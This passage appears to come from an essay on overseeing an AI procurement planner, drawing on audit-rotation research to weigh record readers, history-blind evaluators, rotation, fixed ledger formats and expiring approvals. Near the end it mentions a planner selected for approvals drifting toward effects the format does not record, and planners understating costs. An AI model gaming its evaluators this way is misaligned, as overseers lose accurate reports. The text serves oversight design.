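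Researchers have found that auditors can do worse when they are new to a client. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality financial reports in an audit firm's second and third years with a client than in its fourth to eighth, and no decline after that. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years, and found no evidence that it was more likely after many years.

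A new auditor may not yet know which of a company's explanations to doubt. But these studies mostly covered companies that had chosen to change audit firms, and a company in trouble is more likely to do so. Some of the poor early results may therefore be due to the kind of company that switches. However, Carey and Simnett (2006) studied individual partners in Australia and found that those who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might fail.

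For an AI planner, the findings suggest replacing the record reader every few years, not every quarter. The blind evaluator needs no knowledge of the project, so the company can replace it as often as it likes. If the evaluator is an AI, an engineer can replace it by opening a new conversation. That removes its memory of the project, but a new copy of the same model will probably overlook the same things. Using a different model for the record reader would give the company a better chance of catching them.

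### Can the keeper of the record stay neutral?

The most serious objection to the two-evaluator design is that it moves the commitment from the approver to the record reader. A record reader who has watched Northfield's share rise for five quarters without objecting has a decision to defend by the sixth. Objecting at 80% would raise the question of why they accepted 60%. The record reader also gets used to the numbers, and after five such rises, another ten points may seem unremarkable.

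The record can bias a review toward old aims even if its reader is neutral. The company started the ledger when it wanted lower costs and on-time deliveries, so the ledger measures those. If the board later decides that security of supply matters more, the ledger will still show every saving as progress. A reader who compares each plan with the original mandate may even object to a sensible change of direction because it departs from what people wanted two years ago. The history-blind evaluator has an advantage here because it judges the plan by the aims the company gives it today.

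**Rotating the readers** deals with personal commitment, because a newcomer doesn't have to explain why they failed to object earlier. But the audit studies suggest that a new reader may miss things for the first few years, and the newcomer will probably learn the job from the person who is leaving. Rotation can also change how people propose plans. Loh and colleagues cite an experiment by Brüggen and Luft (2016), in which having different people make the first investment decision and the later funding decision could increase the understatement of costs at the start. A company that selects planners by how many proposals succeed could also encourage them to understate costs.

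**A fixed format** makes it harder for the reader to describe the history in a flattering way. If the ledger always shows the starting share beside the present one, nobody can describe a rise from 20% to 70% as five modest adjustments. But a format includes only what its designers thought of, so a table with columns for price, orders and deliveries would never show that a rival had closed a production line. A planner selected because its plans get approved may also drift towards effects that the format doesn't record, without anybody intending it. An annual review by someone who has not used the format could add missing columns, but the reviewer would probably notice them only after something had gone wrong.

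**Letting past approvals expire** stops old decisions from becoming permanent permissions. The board might rule that any permission lapses after a year unless somebody makes the case for it again. An approval from the second quarter would then no longer count as a reason for a similar move in the eighth, and old aims would be discussed again regularly. But with 40 permissions, the company would need to renew ten a quarter, and people would soon renew them without much thought. Expiry also can't undo what the company did under an approval. Northfield would keep its share of the orders, and the closed production line would stay closed.

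The permission should expire, but the record of what it changed should be kept so that the ledger still has a fixed starting point. Keeping the starting figures for the life of the project also leaves some old aims in the file, so the board can date each aim and mark those it has replaced. The reader can then measure the whole change but judge it by the board's current aims.
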